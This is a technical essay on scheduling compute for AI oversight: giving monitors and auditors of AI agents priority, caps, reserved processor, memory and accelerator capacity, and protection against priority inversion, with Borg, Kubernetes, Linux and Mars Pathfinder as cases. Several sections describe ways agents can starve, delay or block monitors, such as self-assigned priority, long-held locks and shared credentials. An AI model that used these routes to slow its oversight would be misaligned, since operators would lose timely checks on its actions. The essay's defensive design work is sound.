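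The audit could be postponed repeatedly until too little time remains before its deadline. To prevent this, Vestal used an older technique that divides a long, critical task into slices, each with its own early deadline. In two of his three sets of avionics data, slicing combined with his analysis let the processor carry 42% and 59% more work than the traditional method allowed. An operator could similarly divide an overnight audit that needs two hours of server time into eight 15-minute portions, one each hour. If a busy evening delayed the audit, the operator would see a missed portion well before morning.

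Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, found that researchers use "criticality" to mean several things, including importance and the rigour with which engineers must develop a piece of software. They point out that a function may cause harm if it works incorrectly but none if it finishes late. Someone ranking oversight processes should therefore ask what happens if each one is late, which is a narrower question than how important it is.

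### Who gets the top rank in practice

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that decided which programs ran on Google's machines. Borg sorted jobs into priority bands, with monitoring at the top, followed by production services such as Gmail, then batch jobs, then work that could run whenever there was room. To make space for a high-priority job, Borg killed lower-priority ones, starting with the lowest.

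The monitoring in that band presumably checked whether services were healthy, which is different from judging an AI agent's actions. But the reason for the ranking still applies, because operators need monitoring most when machines are overloaded. A high rank in Borg did not make a job start immediately. The median time from submission to running was about 25 seconds, mostly spent installing software, so a monitor that has to respond within ten seconds must already be running when the request arrives.

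AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, guidance for organisations that build agents, instead gives priority to agents that serve users. It recommends running different tiers of agents in separate computing environments, so that background agents cannot take capacity from those that serve users. It also recommends alarms that combine several signs of congestion and, when triggered, automatically block low-priority agents from using their tools.

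The guidance discusses monitoring only as alarms and dashboards that show how much the agents are using, and it does not list AI monitors or auditors among the workloads to protect. If an operator gave a monitor its own tier, the separation AWS recommends would protect it well. But an operator who treats a monitor as another background agent could end up with a system that takes away the monitor's tools when the other agents are busiest.

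Recent research on agent schedulers mostly has the same concern for users. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) cites a case in which background tasks took every available slot and a user's message waited more than six hours. The scheduler it proposes, also called AgentRM, has three queues. Messages from users go in the top queue, tasks that agents create go in the middle, and "maintenance, logging, and periodic tasks" go at the bottom, where an operator would probably also put a collector or an audit. To prevent starvation, AgentRM periodically raises the priority of tasks that have been around for a long time.

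The AgentRM paper tests the system only in simulation. In the heaviest test, ten agents produced 280 turns, each a message and the agent's response. The paper counts 274 of these as starved under first come, first served, 220 under a plain priority queue and none under AgentRM. Strictly, a request cannot starve under first come, first served, so "starved" here presumably means waiting beyond some limit. Even under AgentRM, 269 of the 280 turns were delayed by more than 30 seconds, so avoiding starvation would have done little to help a monitor with a ten-second deadline.

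The ranking may also explain only part of AgentRM's advantage. A tenth of the turns in that test hung, and AgentRM clears hung turns, while the rules it was compared with left them holding their slots. In another test, where 30 turns arrived within three seconds and few hung, AgentRM was about as fast as first come, first served, and no turns starved under any rule. The published results combine all kinds of turns, so they don't show how long logging waited.

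Killing agents to make room, as Borg did with its low-priority jobs, would throw away the context they have built up, so less work is lost if a monitor goes ahead of an agent's next call than if it interrupts the one in progress. Admission control, which limits how many agents run at once, can prevent an overload that priority could not remove. *HiveMind* (2026), which proposes another scheduler for coding agents, lists it among the techniques that such schedulers can borrow from operating systems.

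### When the monitor takes too much

The main objection to giving monitors top priority is that they can leave agents without resources. In the worked example the monitor's load was modest, but a fault could make it send the same request repeatedly, and strict priority would then give it the whole server. OpenAI's 2024 outage, in which a new monitoring service overloaded systems that engineers needed, shows that this is a practical concern. In a smaller reported case, a runaway "heartbeat", a job that runs at regular intervals, used up a service quota and held up every agent on the system.

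The remedy is to cap the top class's share of server time. In the example, the monitor needs one second of server time for every five that the agents use, so on a full server it needs about 17%. A cap of 25% leaves it some room for busy periods and guarantees the agents 75% whatever the monitor does. If the monitor got stuck in a loop while the agents' load was 0.80, they would fall behind by about three minutes of work an hour, whereas without the cap they would get no server time. The cap only has to apply while agents are waiting, so the monitor can still use idle time to catch up.

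A cap that is too low brings back the original problem. At 10%, the monitor would fall behind whenever the agents were busy, even though it had the highest priority. The operator therefore has to measure how much oversight the agents' work requires before choosing the cap, and measure again after changing the monitor or giving it more to read.

Borg gave each user a quota at each priority level and immediately rejected any submitted job that exceeded it. Google sold no more production-priority quota than a group of machines could supply, and charged more for it than for quota at lower priorities. At the lowest priority, every user had unlimited quota but no assurance that a job would ever run. Borg also did not stop one production job to make room for another, which prevented long chains in which each displaced job went on to displace a slightly less important one.

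A quota checked at the start doesn't control what a monitor does after that. Burns and Davis say that a system should limit both how long each run of a task lasts and how often it starts, since exceeding either limit takes time from other tasks. For a monitor that calls a language model, this means limiting both the length and the number of requests. Vestal notes that even unreliable software can have a dependable time limit if the system enforces it from outside. An operator can therefore cap an AI monitor safely without first proving that it will never get stuck in a loop.

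### Rank has to come from identity

Giving oversight a higher priority doesn't work if other programs can choose their own priority. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods. Its *Pod Priority and Preemption* documentation warns administrators that a malicious user could give their own pods the highest possible priority. Kubernetes would then evict other users' pods or leave them waiting. The documentation recommends quotas that prevent ordinary users from creating high-priority pods.

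The same thing could happen with AI agents, even without malice. A developer might mark an agent's requests as urgent to make it faster, and others might copy the setting. Once most agents are in the top class, the monitor shares a queue with them again, and its mean wait in the worked example returns to 24 seconds.

The scheduler should therefore ignore any priority written in the request and rank the request by its sender. Each monitor and agent needs its own credential, such as a cryptographic key, which a gateway verifies before the request joins the queue. The gateway then looks up the sender's rank in a list that only administrators can change. If the monitor and the agents share one account, the gateway cannot tell them apart and has to give them the same rank. The agents must also be unable to read the monitor's credential, so it is better kept off the machines where they run commands.

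An agent may still have useful information about its request, such as how long it expects the work to take. AgentCgroup, the memory controller described earlier, accepts such information as advice, and a scheduler could use it to order requests within the agents' class.

Even with verified identity, an agent can create top-priority work indirectly. If the monitor checks every tool call, an agent stuck in a loop sends it a stream of calls to check, and those checks run at the monitor's priority. The cap protects other agents' work from this stream, but their checks may have to wait behind the looping agent's. The monitor's own queue therefore also needs a fair rule, such as taking one check from each agent in turn. Borg similarly took turns among users within each priority level so that one large job could not hold up everyone behind it.

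## How can a low-priority agent block a high-priority monitor?

Even a monitor with the highest priority has to wait for a lock that an agent holds, and the agent may keep the lock for a long time because its priority is low. This priority inversion can turn a two-second wait into a ten-minute one.

### A two-second write that takes ten minutes

Suppose several processes share one processor core. A monitor has high priority, a group of agents running tests has medium priority, and an agent that writes to a code repository in the background has low priority. The write takes two seconds, and the agent locks the repository during that time so that no other process reads half-changed files. The monitor needs the same lock to check a change.

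| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The low-priority agent locks the repository and starts writing |
| 0.5 s | The monitor preempts the writer and asks for the lock, but has to wait for it, so the writer resumes |
| 1 s | The medium-priority agents start their tests and preempt the writer, which has one second of work left |
| 601 s | The tests end and the writer resumes |
| 602 s | The writer releases the lock and the monitor takes it |

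The monitor waits 601.5 seconds for the repository lock, but would wait only 1.5 seconds without the medium-priority agents. Those agents never use the repository and have lower priority than the monitor, but they still delay it because a scheduler chooses only among processes that are ready to run. While the monitor waits, the scheduler runs the medium-priority agents' tests ahead of the low-priority writer, which can't release the lock until it runs. If new tests kept arriving, the monitor would wait indefinitely.

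Inversion on this scale is uncommon in a well-designed database. *Unfair by design* (2026), which proposes a scheduler for databases, could not produce a lasting inversion with a standard mix of work, because background tasks did very little while they held a lock. A small experiment designed to cause inversion did produce a severe one under Linux's existing scheduling policies. The paper warns that inversion can also happen when user-written database functions do long computations while holding a lock.

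Agents may hold locks for much longer than database tasks do. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at Cursor, a code editor company, where agents claimed tasks through a shared file with a lock. Some agents held the lock too long or did not release it, and others failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that further prompting did not help. The agents had equal status, so this was ordinary waiting, not priority inversion. But a monitor that needed the same file would also have had to wait, whatever its priority.

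### The Mars Pathfinder resets

The best-known case of priority inversion happened on NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which landed in July 1997 and later began resetting its own computer. In *What really happened on Mars?*, Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, explains the fault.

One processor ran all the spacecraft's tasks and exchanged data with the instruments eight times a second over a shared connection called a bus. A scheduling task with almost the highest priority on the spacecraft prepared each exchange, and a distribution task with slightly lower priority passed on the results. A low-priority weather task received its data through a message channel whose software used a lock to protect an internal list.

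The weather task took the lock and was about to release it when several medium-priority tasks preempted it. The distribution task then tried to send new weather data and had to wait for the lock, while the medium-priority tasks still kept the weather task from running. When the scheduling task woke to prepare the next exchange, it detected that the distribution task had not finished. The software treated this as a serious error and reset the computer.

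Engineers call this kind of check a watchdog. The reset preserved the data already collected but delayed the rest of the day's activities until the next day. It also cleared the inversion because it restarted everything, including the weather task. A watchdog on an AI monitor could detect a missed deadline just as quickly, but restarting only the monitor would leave the agent holding the lock.

The engineers ran the same activities repeatedly in a laboratory, using a recording tool they had deliberately left in the flight software, and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. They fixed it by switching on priority inheritance, a setting that makes a task holding a lock run at the priority of any higher-priority task waiting for that lock. Wind River, the maker of the operating system, had left the setting off for this lock to improve performance. The change affected every lock of the same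 type, so the team and Wind River checked for side effects before sending it to Mars. *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999) adds that the spacecraft stored two copies of its software, and that the team always kept one of the originals in case it needed to restart from a clean copy.

The fault appeared only when the weather task was collecting data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy. The team had tested up to the highest data rates it expected, but the rates on Mars were higher. Engineers had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it. They knew about priority inversion and had switched on inheritance for other critical locks, but Reeves says they "just missed" this one, which was in software they had bought. Operators of AI agents could also miss a lock, since common programming tools such as Git and Cargo use shared locks.

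### Priority inheritance and priority ceilings

*Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) analyses two methods of limiting the wait. Under basic priority inheritance, a process that holds a lock takes on the priority of the highest-priority process waiting for that lock, until it releases the lock. In the repository example, the writer would inherit the monitor's priority at 0.5 seconds. The medium-priority agents could not preempt it at 1 second, so it would finish at 2 seconds and the monitor would wait only 1.5 seconds. The tests would start slightly later, after the writer and the monitor had finished.

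A critical section is the work a process does while holding a lock. If *n* lower-priority processes could hold up the monitor through *m* different locks, basic priority inheritance limits the monitor's wait to *n* or *m* critical sections, whichever is smaller. With three agents and four locks, the monitor waits for at most three critical sections. These waits can add up. Suppose the monitor needs the repository and then an audit log, but one agent has locked the repository and needs two seconds to finish, and another has locked the log and needs three. The monitor may have to wait five seconds.

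Basic priority inheritance doesn't prevent deadlock, in which two processes each hold a lock that the other needs. Suppose an agent locks the audit log and is about to lock the repository. The monitor preempts it, locks the repository and then tries to lock the audit log. Neither can continue, even if the agent inherits the monitor's priority. Programmers can avoid this by making every process take locks in the same order, but they need control over all the programs involved.

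The priority ceiling protocol prevents deadlock. Each lock has a ceiling, which is the highest priority of any process that may use it. A process can take a new lock only if its priority is higher than the ceilings of all locks that other processes currently hold. If a process has to wait, the process blocking it inherits its priority.

In the deadlock example, the monitor uses both locks, so both ceilings equal the monitor's priority. When the monitor requests the repository lock, the agent already holds the audit log lock. The monitor's priority does not exceed the audit log's ceiling, so the monitor has to wait even though the repository is free. The agent inherits the monitor's priority, locks the repository, finishes its work and releases both locks, which the monitor can then take.

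Sha and colleagues prove that under this protocol a process waits for at most one critical section of a lower-priority process. In the earlier case, the agent that wanted the audit log could not have locked it while the other agent held the repository. The monitor would therefore wait at most three seconds instead of five.

The protocol requires the operator to know in advance which processes may use which locks, and it makes some processes wait for locks that are free. This could cause a lot of waiting if the monitor may inspect any repository, because every repository's lock would have the monitor's priority as its ceiling and only one agent at a time could hold a repository lock. In that case, basic priority inheritance with a fixed order for taking locks would probably work better.

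*Against priority inheritance* (Yodaiken, 2004) identifies an error in the basic protocol's rule for restoring priorities. Suppose an agent locks the repository and then the audit log, and the monitor starts waiting for the repository. When the agent releases the audit log, the 1990 rule returns the agent to the low priority it had when it took that lock. Medium-priority agents can then preempt it again, although the monitor is still waiting. A correct version has to record which priorities the agent has inherited through each lock and keep the agent at the highest one that still applies.

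Yodaiken, whose company developed a real-time operating system without inheritance in its core, argues that this record-keeping itself causes delays. For very short operations, he recommends forbidding preemption until they finish. Sha and colleagues accept this for very short critical sections, but note that a long one would hold up even high-priority processes that don't need the lock.

Their results for both protocols assume a single processor and processes that never pause to wait for something else. If a process pauses, the ceiling protocol's limit rises by one critical section for each pause. A monitor that calls a remote model three times during a check could therefore wait for four critical sections, or eight seconds if each is a two-second write.

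### The longest time a check can take

Once the wait for locks has a limit, an operator can calculate the longest time that a check can take. Cobham's formula gives only an average, and an average is little comfort if the one late check concerns a command that deletes data. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, use this equation for the worst case:

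*R* = *C* + *B* + Σ ⌈*R* / *T*ⱼ⌉ × *C*ⱼ

- *R* is the longest time between the moment the check is ready to run and the moment it finishes.
- *C* is the most processor time that the check itself can need.
- *B* is the longest that lower-priority processes can hold it up through locks.
- The sum (Σ) covers every process *j* with a higher priority than the check. *T*ⱼ is the shortest time between two starts of that process, and *C*ⱼ is the most processor time it can need each time.
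- The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number, so ⌈*R* / *T*ⱼ⌉ is the largest number of runs of process *j* that can delay the check.

Suppose a check needs three seconds and can wait up to two seconds for a lock. Only the stop control ranks higher, and it runs for one second at most once every ten seconds. Because *R* is on both sides of the equation, the calculation starts from zero and puts each result back in until the answer stops changing:

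*R* = 0 gives 3 + 2 + 0 = 5

*R* = 5 gives 3 + 2 + ⌈5 / 10⌉ × 1 = 6

*R* = 6 gives 3 + 2 + ⌈6 / 10⌉ × 1 = 6

The check always finishes within six seconds, and the gateway waits ten. Agents that rank below the monitor affect the check's finishing time only through *B*, so the operator can add any number of them without pushing a check past six seconds, provided that none holds a lock for more than two seconds.

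A small increase in the limit on *B* can make the check miss its deadline. If an agent could hold the lock for six seconds, the check would take up to ten seconds and just meet the deadline. If the agent could hold it for seven, the check would take up to twelve, because the longer wait leaves time for the stop control to run twice.

More agents do lengthen the monitor's response time if each can trigger checks. Suppose five agents can each trigger one three-second check a minute, and all five do so at once. The monitor handles the checks one after another, so the last waits for the other four. The equation for that last check becomes *R* = 3 + 2 + (4 × 3) + ⌈*R* / 10⌉, which gives 19 seconds. The check misses its ten-second deadline even though the monitor has plenty of time to run all five over the whole minute.

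Records and commands also take time to arrive. If a stop command can reach the machine up to five seconds late, a delayed command and the next on-time command can arrive close together. Audsley and colleagues allow for this by adding the longest delay, *J*ⱼ, to *R* inside the brackets. In the six-second example, ⌈(*R* + 5) / 10⌉ becomes 2 and the worst case rises to seven seconds. Any delay in the record the monitor has to check is added to this, so a record that takes up to two seconds to arrive brings the total to nine seconds.

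These results are only as accurate as the limits used to calculate them. A language model's answers vary in length, so the operator has to cap the length of each verdict before *C* has a definite value. The equation also assumes that a process can take the processor from a lower-ranked one at any time. *Response Time Upper Bounds for Fixed Priority Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Burns, 2008) derives response-time limits for work that the system can interrupt only at certain points or not at all, which is closer to how many model servers operate.

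### Where inheritance does not reach

Priority inheritance shortens a wait only if the system can identify the process that holds the lock and make it finish sooner. *SuperPass* (2026), a study of mobile devices, found that most of the delay from priority inversion came from low-priority lock holders waiting for a turn on the processor, which a higher priority can help with. But an agent that has locked a repository may be waiting for a model's answer or for another agent, and giving it more processor time won't shorten that wait.

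An agent cannot be relied on to release a shared resource quickly. *ToolSched* (2026) points out that an agent in one container by default has no information about agents in other containers. It also describes agents as almost entirely insensitive to timing, because a tool's result becomes more text for the model to read. The software around the agent therefore has to limit how long it can hold a resource.

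When the lock holder is on another machine, the monitor's operating system cannot raise the holder's priority. The usual substitute is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it. If a lease lasts five seconds and the agent can renew it only once, the monitor waits at most ten seconds, even if the agent crashes. This limit holds only if the lock service gives the next lease to the monitor rather than another agent.

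An agent may continue writing after its lease has expired, for example because its machine froze for a few seconds. To prevent this, the lock service can give each lease a higher number than the one before, and the repository can reject any write whose lease number is lower than the highest it has received. However, an agent with a slow write, such as one that takes twelve seconds, then has to split it into parts or start again.

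An operator might also let the monitor end a lease early. Only the monitor should have that right, because agents may try to take resources from one another. *LeaseGuard* (2026) proposes a control that protects the current holder of a shared resource, and reports no unauthorised takeovers in a benchmark with two models.

Database transactions create a similar problem. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, and a database usually keeps the changed rows locked until the transaction ends. If an agent changes a row and then calls a model to decide on the next change before ending the transaction, the row stays locked during the call. An auditor can avoid waiting for the lock by using a snapshot read, which shows the data as they were at one moment and needs no lock on the rows. Many databases support this by keeping earlier versions of rows.

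The auditor then reads slightly old data. If an audit starts at 10:00 and an agent finishes a transaction five seconds later, the change will be missing from that audit, even if the audit runs until 10:20. The next audit can cover it, so this is usually a minor drawback. The database also has to store the old versions for as long as the audit needs them.

Old data are more dangerous when a monitor checks an action before it happens. The monitor might approve a refund because the snapshot shows that the customer has not had one, while another agent is issuing the first refund. The gateway can catch this by comparing version numbers just before the action and requiring a new check if the record has changed. Cursor's engineers tried the same principle with their agents, which could read the shared file freely but could not write to it if it had changed since they read it. Lin found this simpler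 and more robust than locks. If a record changes constantly, however, a monitor might have to repeat its check many times, and then a short lock is better.

A model request that the server cannot interrupt acts like a lock on the server, so even a top-priority monitor has to wait for the request to finish unless the monitor has its own server. The operator can shorten this wait by having the server generate the agent's answer in pieces that each take at most five seconds and check for more urgent requests after each piece. The monitor then waits at most about five seconds for the agent, but the server has to keep its working data for the unfinished answer in memory or recompute it later.

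Cancelling long requests after a time limit is simpler but wastes more work. *HiveMind* estimates that a coding agent's session uses 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, and says that an agent typically cannot recover when a model call fails partway through. A time limit is therefore better as a last resort, for requests that have probably hung.

Some tool services have no record of who is waiting. If a code-search service receives every request through the same account, it cannot put the monitor's search first or speed up the search blocking it. The same problem can occur within a single machine. Yodaiken gives the example of locks that many readers can share. When a high-priority process wanted to write, the Solaris operating system raised the priority of only the first reader. If that reader finished before the others, they continued at low priority and the writer still had to wait.

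Yodaiken's substitute is a program in front of the shared resource that receives all requests and handles them in order of priority. It breaks long requests into parts and checks for more urgent requests after each part. If the operator cannot install such a program, they can limit each search to, say, 20 seconds. The monitor then waits at most 20 seconds for the search in progress, but any legitimate search that needs longer will fail.

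A monitor can also read from a separate copy of the data it needs. On Pathfinder, most tasks read instrument data from a shared area of memory with two buffers, so they did not depend on the message channel that caused the resets. A copy of a repository or database works similarly, but it can be out of date. If it updates once a minute, the monitor may miss up to a minute of changes, or far more if the updates stop and nobody notices. The monitor should therefore be able to see when the copy was last updated.

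A monitor that reads from its own copy of the data can still be slowed down by agents using the same hardware. In Cursor's later design, each worker agent had its own copy of the repository. Once the engineers had limited the agents' memory use, the disk became the bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling code at once and reading and writing many gigabytes a second. A monitor with its own copy on that disk would not have had to wait for the agents' locks, but its reads would still have been slow.

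## How can computing capacity be set aside for oversight?

An operator can reserve part of a resource for oversight, so that agents cannot use all of it. On a processor, a reservation guarantees a program a set amount of time in every period. If a program that checks commands against fixed rules has 20 milliseconds reserved in every 100, it gets a fifth of the processor's time even when hundreds of agents are waiting to run.

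### A budget in every period

Linux can enforce such budgets with a method called the constant bandwidth server. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling*, a process that has used up its budget has to stop until its next period begins. The budget is therefore also a cap, so a checking program stuck in a loop would take at most a fifth of the processor. Among the processes with budget left, the scheduler runs the one with the earliest deadline, which is normally the end of its period.

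The budget can arrive at any point in the period, which lengthens the worst-case wait. Suppose the checking program uses its 20 milliseconds at the start of a period, and a new command arrives just afterwards. The program waits 80 milliseconds for the next period, and may wait another 80 if other reservations go first. The longest gap without service is therefore 2(*P* − *Q*), or 160 milliseconds. If the check needs 40 milliseconds of processor time, it does the first half by 180 milliseconds after the command arrives, waits up to 80 more, and finishes by 280.

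*Compositional Real-Time Scheduling Framework with Periodic Model* (Shin and Lee, 2008) derives these limits for any budget and period. Prosa, a library of computer-checkable scheduling proofs, includes results about the minimum service that such a reservation supplies. The limits do not depend on how many agents are running or what they do, so the team running the monitor can calculate its response times without knowing anything about the agents.

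With the same share of the processor, a shorter period gives faster service. A budget of 2 milliseconds in every 10 is still a fifth of the processor, but the longest gap falls to 16 milliseconds and the 40-millisecond check finishes within 208 milliseconds. However, the processor then switches between programs more often. Shin and Lee assume that switching takes no time, so an operator who chooses very short periods should measure how long it takes.

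The reserved share also has to be larger than the average load. In one of Shin and Lee's examples, a component runs two jobs. One needs 7 milliseconds of processor time in every 50 and the other needs 9 in every 75, so together they use 26% of the processor. If the component receives its reserved time every 10 milliseconds, it needs a 28% share to meet every deadline when it always runs the job with the earliest deadline, and 35% when it always puts the more frequent job first.

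Nesting one reservation inside another, as when a monitor runs in a container inside a virtual machine, increases the share of the processor that must be reserved. Shin and Lee combine two components that need 3.1 and 4.4 milliseconds in every 10, or 75% of the processor in total. To cover both, an outer reservation with a 5-millisecond period has to take 88% of the processor.

Before accepting a new reservation, Linux adds up the shares and by default refuses any reservation that would take the total above 95%. This stops operators from reserving more time than the machine has. Each reservation covers a single task, which cannot start others, so the method suits a small checking program better than a monitor that launches many tools. On a machine with several cores, tasks can miss deadlines even when their reservations add up to less than the total capacity. The operator can avoid this by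 tying each task to one core and checking each core's total separately.

Reservations can also protect ordinary programs from high-priority ones. Phoronix's *Linux 6.12 Scheduler Code Adds SCHED_DEADLINE Servers & Complete EEVDF* describes a new feature that does this, the deadline server. In slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, it reserves 50 milliseconds of every second for ordinary programs, and the kernel uses the reservation only if they have not already had that much time. By Shin and Lee's formula, a reservation of this size can leave ordinary programs waiting for up to 1.9 seconds. An operator's command line would still respond, slowly, but 5% of a core would not be enough for a busy collector.

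The feature originally covered only Linux's normal class of tasks. *Add a deadline server for sched_ext tasks* (2025), a proposed kernel change, explains that long-running real-time tasks could still starve programs that run under a custom scheduler. AgentCgroup manages processor time through the same custom-scheduler mechanism, so moving a monitor to it for better control could remove the monitor's protection against starvation on a kernel without the change.

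### A fixed slice compared with top priority

In the earlier example of a model server, each request took one second on average, and the monitor's requests made up a load of 0.16. With top priority, the monitor's requests waited 1.14 seconds on average and were answered about a second later.

Suppose the operator instead gives the monitor a fixed fifth of the server. Each check now takes five seconds to process, because it runs at a fifth of full speed. The monitor can handle 0.20 checks a second and receives 0.16, so it is busy 80% of the time. The mean wait before processing is 0.8 / (0.20 − 0.16), or 20 seconds, which brings the average total time to 25 seconds. About two-thirds of the checks would miss a ten-second deadline.

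The slice is much slower, but nothing the agents do can change the 20 seconds. With top priority, the agents can still slow the monitor, as in the earlier example, where their longer requests raised its wait to 9.7 seconds. The slice also protects the agents from a faulty monitor, because the monitor can never take more than a fifth of the server.

But the agents in the example have a load of 0.80, and the fixed slice leaves them exactly 0.80 of the server. Because their requests arrive at random, their queue keeps growing when they have no spare capacity. The server's only spare capacity, 4% of the total, is inside the monitor's slice, which is idle 20% of the time. A fixed slice therefore wastes capacity that a busy machine needs, unless others can use the slice when the monitor is idle.

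### Processors, memory and disks on one machine

*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes the Linux feature that divides a machine's resources among groups of processes. The groups form a tree, and each group divides what it receives among the groups below it. A new process normally belongs to the same group as the process that started it, so an agent cannot escape its group's limits by starting more programs.

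Each group normally gets a share of processor time equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the groups that currently have work to run. Every group has a weight of 100 unless the operator changes it. If 300 agents and one monitor each have a group at the same level of the tree, the monitor gets 1/301 of the processor time when all of them are busy. On a machine with 24 cores, that is less than a tenth of one core.

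The operator can avoid this by putting all the agents under one parent group. If that parent has a weight of 400 and the monitoring group has 100, monitoring gets a fifth of the machine whenever it needs it, however many agents are running. On 24 cores, that is 4.8 cores, which is more than some collectors can use. The collectors that Jiang and colleagues examined passed every event through a single thread, so they would benefit from a dedicated core but not from a larger share.

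Linux can also cap a group's processor time. A cap on the agents' parent group keeps the remaining time unavailable to agents even when oversight isn't using it. Heo notes that weights and caps affect only processes under the ordinary scheduler or a custom one that supports them. A real-time process can bypass both, so agents should not have permission to make themselves real-time.

Memory is harder to share than processor time because a program keeps the memory it has taken. The kernel can interrupt an agent's computation within milliseconds, but to take back memory it must move the contents elsewhere, discard data that it can read again from disk, or kill a process. Linux therefore lets administrators protect memory as well as limit it. The kernel never takes memory from a group of processes whose use is below its hard protection level. Under a softer level, the kernel can take the memory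 only when no other memory is available.

Memory protection covers what a group is already using and does not reserve free memory for later. Suppose a collector has 8 gigabytes of protection and currently uses 2. Agents can fill the other 6, and when a burst of records arrives, the collector has to wait while the kernel finds memory for it. A cap on the agents' parent group does keep memory free. On a 128-gigabyte machine, the operator could cap all agents together at 116 gigabytes, protect 8 for oversight and leave 4 for the operating system. Up to 8 gigabytes may sit unused as a result.

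The cap also affects which process the kernel kills when memory runs out. If the agents exceed the cap and the kernel cannot free enough memory, it kills a process only within the agents' group. Without the cap, the whole machine can run out of memory, and the kernel may kill the collector. The operator can also exempt the collector from being killed, but if the collector leaks memory, the kernel will kill other processes instead.

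These settings can fail without an error message in two ways. A group's protection cannot exceed its parent's, so a level set on the collector has no effect against the rest of the machine if its parent group has none. Moving a running process to another group does not move the memory it already holds, so the operator should start the collector in the right group.

Operators can also set weights and caps on disk use, which would help a monitor whose copy of a repository is on the same disk as the agents' files. For weights, the operator can define when the disk counts as overloaded, for example when the slowest 5% of reads take more than 75 milliseconds. When the disk passes that threshold, the kernel slows the flow of requests to it. A lower threshold gives the monitor faster reads but reduces how much data the disk handles in total.

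Many agents run in containers that create their own groups. Heo explains that an operator can allow this safely by letting the agents control the tree below a certain point but not the settings at that point. The agents can then divide their share in any way, but they cannot exceed it.

### Reserving room in a cluster

Kubernetes places pods on machines called nodes. By default, pods can use a node's entire capacity, so they compete with the programs that run the node itself. Kubernetes' *Reserve Compute Resources for System Daemons* explains how to reserve capacity for those programs. In its example, a node has 16 processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. The administrator reserves 1 processor and 2 gigabytes for Kubernetes' own programs, half a processor and 1 gigabyte for the operating system, and half a gigabyte as a safety margin. That leaves 14.5 processors and 28.5 gigabytes for pods.

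The guidance also recommends reserving resources for users' login sessions. This matters for the stop control because an operator must log in before halting an agent from the command line. Administrators can also reserve process numbers. A node has a limited supply of them, and without a free one it cannot start the operator's command, even if it has enough memory.

The reserve does not cover monitors that run as pods, a common way to install them. A monitor in a pod shares the 28.5 gigabytes with the agents. Its memory request protects it, because Kubernetes counts that amount when it decides whether a pod fits on a node. The scheduler never places pods on the node if their memory requests would add up to more than 28.5 gigabytes.

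Pods can use more memory than they request. Suppose 100 agents each request 230 megabytes, roughly what a coding agent needs between bursts, and the monitor requests 4 gigabytes. These requests total 27 gigabytes, which fits. If two agents then run tests that each need another 3.8 gigabytes, the agents alone use 30.6 gigabytes, and Kubernetes starts removing pods. It removes pods that have exceeded their requests first, so the monitor is fairly safe while it stays within its 4 gigabytes. But removal takes time, and memory can run out first. Memory limits on the agents' pods would prevent this, but tests that exceeded the limits would be killed.

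A high priority class helps the monitor get onto a full node, because Kubernetes removes lower-priority pods to make room for it. The class does not give the monitor a larger share of the processor once it is running. The monitor needs a processor request to get a larger share, and Kubernetes translates that request into a control-group weight.

Administrators can also enforce the reserve as a cap on system programs. If the reserve is too small, however, the node can deny processor time to critical services, kill them or prevent them from starting new processes. The Kubernetes documentation therefore recommends limiting only the pods at first, and capping system programs only after measuring what they use. Even then, capping processor time is described as less risky than capping memory. It makes sense to cap processor time first for oversight programs too, because a collector that gets too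 little of it falls behind, while one that exceeds a memory cap may be killed and lose the records it was holding.

### Sharing an accelerator

Programs can share an accelerator (the specialised chip that runs a language model) by taking turns or by each using a separate part of it.

With time-slicing, each program has the chip's computing units to itself for a short turn. This is simple and leaves little capacity idle, but the programs still share the chip's memory. If the agents' program has already filled it, the monitor cannot load its model or use its turns. If all turns are equal, the monitor also gets a smaller share of computing time as more programs join.

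Partitioning divides a chip's computing units and memory in hardware. Nvidia's version can split some of its chips into up to seven parts. A program in one part cannot take memory from another, so partitioning is close to giving the monitor a small chip of its own. However, the parts come in fixed sizes, and agents cannot borrow the monitor's part when the monitor is idle. A small part also limits which model the monitor can use. A model with eight billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes and would not fit in a part with 10. The operator would have to compress the model, choose a smaller one or pay for a larger part.

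### Inside a model server

Monitors and agents often share an accelerator through a model server, a program that loads one model and answers requests from many users. An operating-system reservation can't set aside capacity for the monitors within the server, because the operating system manages the server as a single program, so the server must divide the work.

The server handles many requests as a batch to use the chip efficiently. In each step, it produces the next token for every request in the batch and uses any remaining capacity to read new prompts, often a piece at a time so that a long prompt does not hold up the others. Suppose a step takes 50 milliseconds and can process 2,000 tokens, or 40,000 a second. If the agents have sent prompts totalling 400,000 tokens and the server reads them in order of arrival, a monitor's request waits ten seconds before the server starts reading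 it. If the server instead reserves a quarter of each step for the monitor, it reads a 20,000-token request in 40 steps, or two seconds, however much the agents have sent. It then takes another second to produce a 20-token verdict, at one token per step.

The batch also needs memory. The server stores intermediate results for each token it has read or written, so that it does not have to compute them again at the next step. Their size depends on the model. A model with 32 layers might store 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes a number, that is about 131 kilobytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for an agent's trajectory of 100,000 tokens.

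A model that takes up 16 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte chip leaves room for about 488,000 tokens. If agents' requests occupy 480,000 of them, a monitor's 20,000-token request cannot start, even if it is first in the queue. It has to wait until an agent's request finishes or the server evicts one, discarding that request's stored results and recomputing them later. Recomputing 100,000 tokens takes at least 2.5 seconds on this server, so eviction delays the agent a little without losing any of its work. Reserving capacity for the monitor therefore requires setting aside memory as well as a share of each step. If the server always keeps room for 20,000 tokens, one check can start without an eviction.

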